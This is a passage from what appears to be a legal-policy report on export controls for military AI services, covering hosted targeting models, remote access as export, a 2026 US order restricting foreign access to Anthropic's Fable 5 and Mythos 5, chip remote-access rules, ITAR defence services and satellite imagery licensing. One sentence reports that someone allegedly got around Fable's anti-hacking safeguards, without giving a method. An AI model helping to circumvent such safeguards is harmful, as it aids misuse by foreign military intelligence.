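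Some governments now add items to their control lists without unanimous agreement in the regimes. By May 2025 all EU members had accepted commitments beyond what the regimes had agreed, and the Commission added the items to the EU's dual-use list in an update that took effect on 15 November 2025. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes them as responses to risks on which the regimes could not reach unanimity. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the EU had never before listed emerging technologies without agreement in the regimes, and that these items have their own "500" series of numbers. The Commission updated the list again in September 2026, adding items that include advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods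 with military potential* (2026).

A rule made this way applies only in the countries that adopt it, so a supplier elsewhere can take the business. Controls on chips make it harder for C's army to buy the hardware for the installed version, but they do not stop it from using a model on servers abroad. They may therefore push the army towards the hosted version, which the lists handle worst.

SIPRI suggests that Wassenaar or the EU add entries for sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make models and training data easier to classify. Such parameters can be too narrow. Those in the American imagery control described one way of building a detector, and developers had others. SIPRI also wants governments to state which uses of AI should trigger controls, for example integration into fully autonomous weapons, and to publish guidance on when a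 model or data set counts as "required" or "specially designed or modified". Governments can publish guidance without Russia's consent, and a few worked examples could settle cases such as the fine-tuned planning model, where a company now has to guess.

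## When remote access counts as an export

A supplier needs an export licence only if it exports something. Supplying the installed version almost certainly counts, because governments have long treated sending software electronically as an export. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom would probably count the hosted version as an export too. The US Commerce Department advised companies for years that remote use of software was not an export, but told one AI company in June 2026 that it was.

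### The hosted version step by step

In a 2025 commentary on surveillance tools sold as a service, Kolja Brockmann and Lauriane Héau of SIPRI identify four actions that might each count as an export: the software provider uploads the program to a cloud server, whoever controls access allows the customer to use it, the cloud provider's staff may open the software for maintenance, and the customer downloads the results. To decide whether any of these is an export, and whose, an official has to establish where the server, the software provider, the cloud provider and the customer are, and who effectively controlled access each time.

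Suppose that A is Germany and that B and C are both outside the European Union. Germany's licensing office, BAFA, covers this kind of service in its guidance on intangible transfers, *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)*. When the company uploads its listed model to the rented servers in B, BAFA treats that as an export to B, no matter who uses the model later. It compares storing listed technology on a foreign server to mailing a sealed package abroad for storage. The company is the exporter because it controls and initiates the upload.

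Under the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, guidance updated in March 2021, whether a transfer counts as an export depends only on where the exporter and the intended recipient are, not on where the server is. If a British company uploads controlled material to servers abroad and only people in Britain open it, the company needs no licence.

The second step matters most because it involves the army. BAFA treats granting access as an export by "making available", which EU law has explicitly named as a form of export since 2009. The army doesn't have to download anything, because BAFA reasons that a customer who may use software at any time is in practice as well placed as one who possesses it. For this step, BAFA also considers the location of the person who controls whether access is granted, regardless of where the server is.

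BAFA's general definition of making available fits this conclusion poorly. It describes a supplier who has released technology and can no longer control or prevent later access. A company that hosts a model can do both, since it can close the army's account at any time, so it could argue that it has exported nothing. BAFA's passage on software as a service supports the opposite view, because its only test is whether the customer has standing use of the software. The company would have a better case if its staff opened the service for one job at a time. The guidance is not binding, so a court could take either view.

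Maintenance involves the cloud provider's staff in B. If the company deliberately gives a foreign administrator unrestricted access to a network that holds listed technology, BAFA treats this as another export. It usually does not if nobody intends the administrator to read the listed files and effective safeguards prevent it. Britain similarly requires a licence if the staff overseas can review the technology. Under British guidance, the technology's owner is solely responsible, even after delegating access control to the cloud provider. Maintenance access deserves more attention than it gets, because an administrator who can copy the model's weights gains far more than the army does.

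BAFA says that sending the software's results may count as technical assistance or brokering if the results are themselves listed, and that the service provider, the company that uploaded the software or the user who entered the data could be responsible. In its example, an engineer uses engine-design software on a foreign server. Entering listed equations exports them to the server's country, and the software then automatically sends the listed results to wherever the request came from.

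A targeting service differs from this example in its inputs and outputs. Drone video of a road is not listed technology. A list of targets describes the enemy's vehicles but not how to build or operate a weapon. So the transfer of results will usually not be an export, even though it is the only step at which the army receives something it can act on.

### Four national answers

According to SIPRI, the Dutch position is similar to the British one and depends on where the software's user is. The Dutch government lists the non-physical transfer of software among its "strategic services", which follow the same rules as exports of goods.

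The British guidance mainly concerns technology, and an officer who uses a hosted model sees no technical information about it. But the Export Control Organisation's older *Guidance on the transfer abroad of controlled military technology and software* also applies the controls to military software sent electronically. In May 2025 the UK government issued a general licence for individual use, *Access Overseas to Software and Technology for Military Goods*, presumably because such access needs a licence. SIPRI also places Britain among the states that look at where the user is.

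The table applies when the software is on a control list, the supplier is in the country named at the top, and B and C are outside the EU. The American column covers only the dual-use items that the Commerce Department licenses.

| | Germany | Netherlands | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upload to servers in B** | Export to B | Not by itself | Not by itself | Export to B, unless the encryption rule applies |
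| **Access for the army of C** | Export by making available | Export to C | Transfer to C | Not an export under opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014; treated as one in the June 2026 letter |
| **Maintenance by staff in B** | Export, unless safeguards keep them out | Probably an export if they gain access | Transfer if they can review the technology | Depends on whether they can see controlled technology or source code |
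| **Results sent to C** | Possibly assistance or brokering, if the results are listed | Unclear | Transfer only if they contain controlled technology | Export only if they contain controlled technology |
| **Does encryption remove the need for a licence?** | No | Unclear | No | Sometimes |

These answers also give state B little say. Under the British guidance, material uploaded from abroad to a server in Britain doesn't need a British licence to leave again. Suppose an American company puts a dual-use model on British servers and lets the army of C use it. The upload is an export to a close ally, so any licence the company needs should be easy to get. The army's use is not an export under Commerce's published opinions, and it is not an export from Britain as long as nobody in Britain controls the access. Unless Commerce attaches conditions to the upload or sends the company a letter, neither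 government reviews the army's use.

Germany's guidance leaves a smaller gap. If a company moves listed technology from one non-EU country to a server in another, and its staff in Germany then grant access, BAFA does not count this as an export. It might count it as brokering, which has its own licensing rules.

The EU was still drafting common guidelines on intangible transfers when Brockmann and Héau wrote. SIPRI thought harmonisation unlikely because member states still disagreed on key points. In October 2025 the industry association DIGITALEUROPE published its own draft, *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers*. The association blames the ambiguous definition of "export" for differing requirements within the EU and extra costs to exporters. It is unclear whether the EU has since adopted its common guidelines.

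### What the American encryption rules cover

The Commerce Department does not count sending or storing dual-use software abroad as an export if strong end-to-end encryption prevents the cloud provider and its agents from accessing it. According to SIPRI, the software must also be unclassified, must not be meant for a party on the US entity list (foreign organisations that face special licence requirements) and must not be stored on a server in a country under an arms embargo.

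The State Department has had a similar rule for military items since March 2020. It covers unclassified technical data, which in the department's regulations includes software directly related to military items. The data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may hold the means to decrypt it. The sender must not intentionally send the data to Russia or any country to which the United States bars arms exports, or store it there.

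Both rules suit a company that keeps drawings or program files on foreign servers. They help much less with a hosted model, because a server normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Some processors can keep a program's working memory encrypted so that the cloud operator can't read it, and a company might argue that this meets the standard. The rules also don't address the army's access, because the army is an authorised user whether or not the model is encrypted. Brockmann and Héau warn that relying on encryption alone could draw attention away from end users and end uses, and could make investigations harder for states that lack the forensic tools to retrace who had access.

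### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A case unrelated to targeting tested the American position on access. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in hacking. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

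The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass had turned up only minor security flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

Companies had received such letters before, mostly about chips and chipmaking equipment for particular buyers in China. Commerce had never used one to restrict access by every foreign national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

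On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce relented further on 30 June. S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Licence applications, by contrast, go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review.

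Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets it impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This second provision does not fit well with an order that covered every foreign national, including those from allied countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement.

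### Whether access is a "release"

The letter relied on two kinds of export. One is sending or taking the model out of the United States. The other is the deemed export, which occurs when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. American law treats that release as an export to the person's home country. Either way, the government has to show that a user who types a question and reads an answer has received the model or some of its technology.

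Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user has not received the model's technology, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The Bureau's three advisory opinions on cloud services, still on its website, go further and hold that using software remotely is not an export unless technology or source code is also transferred.

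Commerce's best reply is that a determined user could recover much of what a model can do through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. This doesn't require access to the weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule.

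That comparison works well for a foreign engineer in California but less well for an army in C. The exemption for object code applies to releases inside the United States, so a company that sends object code abroad still exports it. The hosted version is protected because only answers leave the server.

However, a targeting service's answers may together give the user more than a general chatbot's do. The army uploads its own video and gets back the position and type of each vehicle in it. After some months it could have thousands of images with the enemy's vehicles marked, which is the kind of material it would need to train its own detector. The munitions list may cover such a labelled set as technology. No single reply amounts to a training set, so it is hard to say at which reply the export would happen.

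Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the order might have controlled: the weights, certain dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model. Controlling the weights has the firmest legal basis, but because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, it would affect only employees who are not American citizens or permanent residents. Controlling outputs is also arguable, because "technology" includes information necessary to use a controlled item, and a working method of attack could be technology for a hacking tool. Rozenshtein finds it far from clear that merely using the model is an export.

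The reading based on outputs avoids the argument over release because the user plainly receives the output. But the letter named the models, not any kind of output or any controlled item the outputs would help to build. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary". Even if a court accepted this reading, Commerce would gain little control over the hosted version, because outputs such as the coordinates of an enemy truck are not technology, though instructions for operating a missile launcher might be.

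Other objections concern the statute. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, as a sign that the department lacks that power now. The inference is reasonable, although American courts give little weight to bills that have not become law. A stronger objection is that Commerce itself had told companies the opposite since 2009.

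Legion, an American startup that builds litigation software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)), and that the model and its outputs are informational materials, which a separate law on emergency powers protects from control. It is unclear how the case ended. American courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order once the government has lifted it, so the suit may well have produced no ruling on whether access is an export.

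Commerce's old opinions on the hosted version therefore remain in place, alongside a letter that contradicts them. A company that supplies a general language model to foreign officers can rely on the opinions until it receives its own letter. Neither the opinions nor the letter covers models on the State Department's munitions list, which very probably includes a model built for targeting.

### The Remote Access Security Act

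The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Wise (2026), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring. The Senate companion bill, S. 3519, has bipartisan sponsorship from David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons. The legislation was still pending at the end of June.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. congressional bill, would let the Commerce Department license and penalise remote access as a separate activity, alongside exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under U.S. jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Access would count if it was purposeful, knowing,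 reckless or negligent, but the bill would not reduce what prosecutors must prove about a defendant's state of mind in a criminal case.

This definition would settle most of the argument over release, because it doesn't require the user to copy or see the technology. Hosting the servers abroad wouldn't protect the supplier, since American items generally stay under American jurisdiction abroad. The definition would cover an officer in C who queries an American model on a server in B. It would also cover remote access to a chip. Wise describes the bill as a response to Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres to reach computing power that they couldn't import.

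Commerce would have to write rules before anyone needed a licence under the bill, and keep two congressional committees informed as it did so. The bill's definition covers only items under the Export Control Reform Act. Military items fall under a different statute, so the bill would cover the general model that staff officers use for planning but not the purpose-built targeting model, which the State Department would have to control under its own rules.

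### Licensing chips by whom they serve

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted on remote use of chips without waiting for the Senate. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies the licence requirement to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company with headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

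"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the processing performance of data centres that work together as a single network, so they can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers.

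The rule continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and later sells a large volume of computing power to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Centres that served such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

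It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States that report their shipments. It formally repeals the January 2025 rule on AI models, removing the list entry for the weights of the most powerful models. Commerce can now require a licence for a chip because of who rents time on it.

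This approach avoids the question that complicated the June order, because a chip is an object that crosses a border. The bureau calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls, which already require a licence to send such chips to companies based in the same countries. But a data centre in the United States that buys its chips there exports nothing, so the rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia, though the Remote Access Security Act could.

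### What each control would mean for an army's targeting service

A control on access covers the relationship between the supplier and the army. If Commerce had the power the bill describes, it could require an American company to get a licence before officers in C used its model. The department could then ask who the officers were and what they wanted the model for, and refuse the licence or set conditions. This would apply whatever the size of the service and wherever it was hosted. But the control would depend on American jurisdiction over the item, so Commerce would have no say if a Chinese company offered its own model on its own chips.

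A control on hardware covers the relationship between the chip supplier and the data centre, and the November rule does not take the army's conduct into account. Suppose that C is under no American arms embargo and its army rents a targeting service from an American company. The rule does not cover that sale, even if the army has a record of attacking civilians, because the customer is not from one of the listed countries. If a Chinese company supplies the service instead and runs its model on American chips in Malaysia, the rule may apply because the company is headquartered in China. The data centre's operator would need to know that it was serving a Chinese company, but might never learn that an army was using the results.

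The threshold is also less likely to cover small services, because it is set at the scale of computing power needed to train or run advanced models. An image-recognition model that finds vehicles in drone footage would probably need a small fraction of 760 H100s, even with many drones in the air. A hardware control can therefore make it harder for a rival state's companies to develop strong models while leaving its army free to use a modest one every day. A large language model answering questions for a whole general staff might come closer to the limit.

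The two controls also affect the other versions differently. In the installed version, access rules add nothing to the ordinary software licence, so only the chip controls make a difference. In the analyst version, access rules don't apply because nobody in C has access to the model. The chip rule could still apply, since it covers computing power provided "to or for" a customer, but only above the threshold and for customers from the listed countries. Where it doesn't apply, the army is receiving a report written by people, and a government that wants to license that has to control the help itself.

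## Controls on assistance and intelligence services

A government can also require a licence for work a company does for a foreign army, even if the company exports nothing. The United States has the most developed rules of this kind, under which such work can count as a defence service.

### The American defence service

The current definition of a defense service covers helping a foreign person to develop, modify, maintain, operate or use an item on the US Munitions List, giving that person controlled technical data, and training foreign military units. According to eCFR's *Defense service*, an entry in the US government's online edition of its regulations, training includes informal instruction, correspondence courses and military advice. The help counts whether it is given in the United States or abroad.

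The rule binds American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as foreigners while they are in the United States. An American engineer who takes a job with a foreign company is still bound by it. A company that wants to provide a defence service normally signs a technical assistance agreement with its customer, and the State Department must approve it before work starts. Some customers in Australia and the United Kingdom face fewer obstacles under a licence exemption for defence trade that the State Department finalised in December 2025.

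The State Department reads "assistance" broadly. In an August 2026 rule on civil aircraft fitted with missile defences, it explained that repairing the ordinary commercial brakes of an aircraft on the munitions list is a defence service, because working brakes help keep the aircraft available to its foreign owner. Helping a customer prepare an aircraft for missile defences is also a defence service, even before anyone installs them. By the same reasoning, a technician who repairs the commercial server on which C's army runs a listed targeting model is probably providing a defence service.

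Suppose that state A is the United States and the targeting model is on the munitions list. The three jobs the company might do for C's army then look like this:

- **Tuning the model on the army's own footage.** This is modification of a listed item for a foreign person, so the company needs approval. If the company starts from an unlisted civilian model and turns it into a targeting model for the army, it is developing a listed item, which the definition also covers.
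- **Training the operators.** Teaching officers to use the listed model is assistance in its use. With an unlisted language model, a lesson on logging in is hardly military training, but a course on planning an attack with it probably is.
- **Running the model for the army.** In the hosted version, the company helps the army to use a listed item, and no one has to decide whether access is an export. In the analyst version, only the company uses the model, and the army reads the results.

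The analyst version is the hard case. A government lawyer could argue that a report locating enemy howitzers helps the army use its own artillery, which is a listed item. But the report would be equally useful to an army that planned to avoid the howitzers. The lawyer could also call the report military advice, although the definition mentions advice only as a form of training.

Much therefore depends on whether the model is listed. One entry covers software that is specially designed for intelligence purposes and analyses the electromagnetic spectrum. The State Department added these words as a temporary measure in 2015, after finding that exporters might read a revised entry as excluding intelligence-analytics software. In August 2026 it extended the measure for another two years. The entry clearly covers a program that sorts intercepted radio signals. It could also cover a model that analyses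 drone video, because light is part of the spectrum, though the drafters probably did not intend to include all software that analyses camera images.

The US government has enforced these rules against people who sold intelligence work. In September 2021 the Justice Department announced that three former American intelligence and military personnel would pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. They had worked for a company in the United Arab Emirates that carried out hacking operations for the Emirati government, and they had no State Department approval for the defence services they provided. The case involved systems built for hacking and intelligence gathering, so it doesn't settle whether the rules apply when the customer receives only a report.

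### The 2024 proposal

On 29 July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed to control two kinds of assistance under the munitions list "regardless of whether a defense article is involved".

The entry on intelligence assistance would cover help to a foreign government, unit or force, or its agent, that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities". This would include planning, conducting, evaluating and "providing analysis for" such activities. The department added the phrase about analysis because it believes analysis can give a critical advantage even if the analyst has no part in collecting the information. This entry would apply only to help given for compensation.

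The entry on military assistance would cover help with organising forces, with planning, leading or evaluating military operations, and with improving military capabilities through advice or training. It would apply even to unpaid help. The department argued that such help can destabilise a region as much as a weapon can.

The analyst version would clearly fall under the intelligence entry, since the company is paid to analyse an army's reconnaissance video. On a natural reading the hosted version would too, although the company could argue that a program which runs without its staff is a product and not assistance. The proposal doesn't directly address automated analysis. Ranking targets might also count as planning an operation. The department said that merely exporting software would not be a defence service under the intelligence entry, so supplying the installed version would still fall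 under the ordinary item controls.

The proposal covers a broad range of activities, then exempts some of them. Both entries would exempt medical, translation, financial, insurance, legal, scheduling and administrative services; Americans drafted into a foreign army; and teaching based entirely on general science. The intelligence entry would also exempt lawful work by American agencies, the maintenance or repair of software and equipment, and information technology services for ordinary business activities.

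The department said the last exemption was meant for general infrastructure on which organisations run specialised applications, including remote data centres and services sold by subscription. In the worked example, the company that rents out servers in B could probably rely on it, but the company that runs the targeting model on them could not. The exemption appears only in the intelligence entry, so a cloud provider whose servers are used to plan military operations would have to argue that renting out servers isn't the kind of help the military entry describes.

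Compensation would include gifts, lodging and political favours as well as money. The department used a compensation test to exclude volunteers, such as hobbyists who comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine. It was not sure this was the best test, and asked if the test should instead be whether the foreign customer had requested the help. For a targeting service, the choice matters little unless a company provides it for free, as one might for an ally at war.

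### Objections and status

Companies broadly accepted that the rules needed clarifying but complained about their breadth. Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed ITAR Defense Services Expansion to Cause Licensing Struggles, Industry Says* (2024) summarises the comments. The Satellite Industry Association pointed out that "intelligence" can mean commercial news and information, and asked the department to cover only activities unique to foreign military and intelligence agencies. University export control officers wanted an exemption for work based entirely on open sources, partly on free speech grounds. The Aerospace Industries Association feared that companies would need licences from both State and Commerce for the same job.

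The NDIA, an American defence industry association, objected that the proposal leaves "intelligence activities" undefined. It worried that a company could need a licence to give a standard marketing briefing that explained how American products would improve a foreign army. Its suggested definition includes surveillance, reconnaissance and the analysis of information for defence purposes. Finding military vehicles in drone video fits that definition easily, so even the industry's narrower text would probably cover the worked example.

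The NDIA also suggested exempting information technology services not built or modified for foreign military or intelligence users. The exemption would cover a general language model that staff officers happen to use. It would also leave the same gap as the control lists, because a foreign army could adapt a civilian edition itself.

The two sides disagreed most about workload. The department expected few applications, because companies usually provide such services together with a listed item and so already need approval. HawkEye 360, which sells geospatial analytics, replied that licence reviews for its products often take a year or more, and that a ruling on which agency has jurisdiction sometimes takes several years. HawkEye 360 has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but such delays would matter to any army that needs a targeting service during a war.

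*Does the Proposed New ITAR Definition of Defense Services Catch*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls the two new entries "an excellent idea".

The department extended the comment period to 15 October 2024. In *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (Stagg, 2025), a lawyer at Holland & Knight counts at least 27 comments and traces the effort to proposals in 2011, 2013 and 2015. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates, ITAR Changes* (2025) reported that the department was aiming for a final rule in December 2025. The old definition was still in force on 8 June 2026. It is unclear whether the department has finished the rule since then, and a company should plan on the old definition until it does.

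### Americans who support foreign military intelligence

The Commerce Department has a narrower rule that already covers finished reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) introduced it in January 2021 to carry out a 2018 law requiring the government to control Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services. Americans need a licence to support a military-intelligence user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia or Venezuela, or in a country that the United States broadly embargoes or has on its terrorism list, such as Iran. These users include the intelligence and reconnaissance units of a country's armed forces.

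The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines "support" to include performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist or benefit the user. The bureau applies a presumption of denial to licence applications. It can also notify a person individually that an activity needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026 under a different provision. The rule does not apply where another department, such as State, already requires a licence.

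If C is Cambodia and the customer is a reconnaissance unit of its army, an American company needs a licence to supply any of the three versions. The company can't avoid the rule by using an unlisted model, keeping the model on its own servers or sending only reports written by its staff. But if the customer is an artillery brigade, the company may be able to argue that it isn't supporting military intelligence. If C is outside the group, the rule doesn't apply, whatever the army's record.

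In December 2022, Congress widened the underlying power to cover foreign military and security services as well as intelligence services. On the same day as State's proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using this power to add military users, military production and a broader group of intelligence users to the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Urges BIS to Scale Back, Clarify Proposed End-User Controls* (2024) reported that companies and trade groups said the change would burden both sides and help foreign competitors. As of mid-August 2026, the rule still covered only military intelligence.

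### Europe, Israel and China

The EU's dual-use regulation defines "technical assistance" as technical support for repair, development, manufacture, testing or maintenance, or any other technical service, including instruction, advice and consulting, even by telephone. But it controls this assistance only when it relates to a listed dual-use item and the authorities have told the provider that the item may be put to a use that triggers the catch-all controls, such as a military end use in an embargoed country. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

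The EU relies mostly on its members' own laws to control help with military items. Under a joint action of 2000, governments agreed to control assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction, but only to consider controlling assistance for other military uses in embargoed countries. A finished report on enemy vehicles normally falls outside these rules because it is not technical support for any item. EU arms embargoes often also ban other services related to military activities, which could include such a report.

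Britain's general control on technical assistance also concerns weapons of mass destruction, and its sanctions add bans for particular countries. The Export Control Act 2002 gives ministers a broader power, because it defines technical assistance as services that people can use in connection with the development, production or use of any goods or technology. Artillery counts as goods, and people firing it can use a list of targets, so ministers could probably require licences for targeting services by order, without a new act of Parliament.

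Israel's Defense Export Control Law of 2007 expressly covers services. An Israeli company needs a licence to provide a foreign customer with a service relating to defence equipment, including its operation, modification and maintenance. The law also controls defence know-how, which includes knowledge about how armed forces organise, train and fight. A company usually needs a separate marketing licence before it starts promoting a sale, so the government can object before the company signs a contract. Running a listed model for C's army would very probably be a controlled service. It is less certain that the law would control a report that only gives enemy positions, but a report that recommends how to attack them looks more like know-how.

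China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, controls services as well as goods and technologies. Its definition of military products includes related services for military purposes, and only companies with state approval may export them. On its face, the law covers military AI supplied as hosted access or as analysts' work, even if no goods or technology are transferred. Outsiders can learn little from it about which sales Beijing would refuse.

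| Rules | What brings a service under control | Finished report on enemy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| **US State Department, current** | Help with a listed item, or military training | Unclear |
| **US State Department, 2024 proposal** | Paid help with foreign intelligence activities | Covered |
| **US Commerce Department** | Known benefit to military intelligence in certain countries | Covered for those countries |
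| **EU dual-use regulation** | Technical support for a listed item with a specified end use | Normally outside |
| **United Kingdom** | Technical support linked to weapons of mass destruction, or a sanctions ban | Normally outside |
| **Israel** | Service relating to defence equipment, or military know-how | Possibly covered |
| **China** | Related services for military purposes | Covered by the law's wording |

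### Satellite imagery as a licensed data service

Governments already license commercial satellite imaging, a business that sells armies information but no equipment. Under a 1992 law, a private company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to operate an imaging satellite from the United States.

Since July 2020 NOAA has sorted satellite systems by whether competitors can match them. If foreign companies already sell much the same images, the licence carries only basic conditions. If only other American companies can match the system, the government can also order the operator to stop collecting or selling certain images for a time, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. A system with no equal anywhere may face further temporary conditions. These temporary limits can apply to a particular area and leave the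 licence in force.

A stricter rule applies to Israel. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For years NOAA set the limit at two metres per pixel, then changed it to 0.4 metres in 2020 because foreign companies were selling sharper images. The government doesn't always use its legal powers to restrict images. At the start of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, it instead bought exclusive rights to a commercial satellite's images of the country. It can also cut off a customer it supplies itself, as it did to Ukraine in March 2025.

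Germany's Satellite Data Security Act of 2007 controls sales of high-grade satellite data order by order. The seller has to assess how detailed the images are, what area they show, how quickly the customer will get them and who the customer is. If the combination is sensitive, the seller needs the government's permission to deliver.

An operating licence would suit a hosted targeting service well because the supplier can see which army is asking and can refuse or delay an answer. Delays matter in targeting, as they do in imagery, because a truck's position is much less useful the next day. The licence could let the government suspend use in one region while leaving the rest of the contract in place, without anyone having to decide whether each answer was an export.

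The comparison with imaging satellites has limits. A government can find a satellite's operator because the satellite is expensive, needs a launch and stays visible in orbit, but a small team can train a vehicle detector and rent servers for it without anyone noticing. American satellite licences apply to operators and their images, but not to an analyst who buys the images and sells a list of targets based on them. Detecting vehicles is also no longer rare, so if governments relaxed controls whenever foreigners sold something similar, they would probably soon have little left to control.

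### Sanctions on imagery suppliers

A government can still punish a supplier that is outside its licensing system. On 26 January 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Spacety, a Chinese satellite company, and its Luxembourg subsidiary. It alleged that Spacety had supplied Terra Tech, a Russian company, with radar satellite images of places in Ukraine that were meant to support combat operations by the Wagner mercenary group. Spacety denied any dealings with Wagner. The sanctions froze any assets the two companies had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them.

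The United States had already sanctioned Chang Guang Satellite, another Chinese company, for allegedly supplying imagery to Wagner when, in April 2025, the State Department accused it of directly supporting attacks on American interests by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The company called the accusation fabricated and said it had no business with Iran or the Houthis. AFP had reported in 2023 on a contract under which Wagner acquired two of Chang Guang's satellites through a second Chinese company, which gives some independent support to the earlier allegation. The department did not publish orders, payments or images that would let outsiders check the Houthi accusation.

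Both allegations concern images, and an army that buys images still has to find the targets in them. A company that supplied a list of targets would be helping more directly, but the American government could sanction it in the same way, because sanctions do not require a listed item or an export. However, sanctions come after the service has started, and they have little effect on a company with no American customers, bank accounts or suppliers.

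### What assistance rules add to each version

These controls matter most for the analyst version, because the item controls barely cover it. An American company already needs a licence to send reports to military intelligence in one of the named countries. For other armies, it is doubtful whether a licence is needed, and the 2024 proposal would clearly require one.

When a company hosts the model, the existing definition of a defence service lets the State Department avoid the dispute over remote access, provided that the model is on its munitions list. If staff officers rent a general language model, the company does not clearly provide a defence service until it trains them in military planning or adapts the model for them.

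For the installed version, controls on assistance matter least at delivery, when the copy itself requires a licence, and more afterwards. The enemy will repaint its vehicles or bring in new ones, and the army may need the company's engineers to retrain the model. Each round of retraining can need approval, so the government keeps some influence over a copy it can no longer recall. An army with good engineers of its own can retrain the model without the company's help.

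These controls depend heavily on the supplier being American. In its August 2026 aircraft rule, the State Department gave up control over some maintenance partly because foreign competitors offered the same work without similar regulation. If European governments don't require licenses for targeting reports, American companies will make the same argument against U.S. controls on them.

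## Assessing the risk before a licence is granted

Once an official finds that the company needs a licence, they must decide whether to grant one. The most widely shared tests for that decision are in the Arms Trade Treaty. Under the treaty, these tests don't apply to a targeting service, but European and British officials apply very similar ones to everything on their military lists.

### What a government has to know

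Article 6 of the treaty prohibits three kinds of transfer outright. A party may not authorise a transfer that would break a binding measure of the UN Security Council, such as an arms embargo, or violate the party's obligations under other treaties. It also may not authorise a transfer if it "has knowledge" at the time of authorisation that the items would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians or certain other war crimes.

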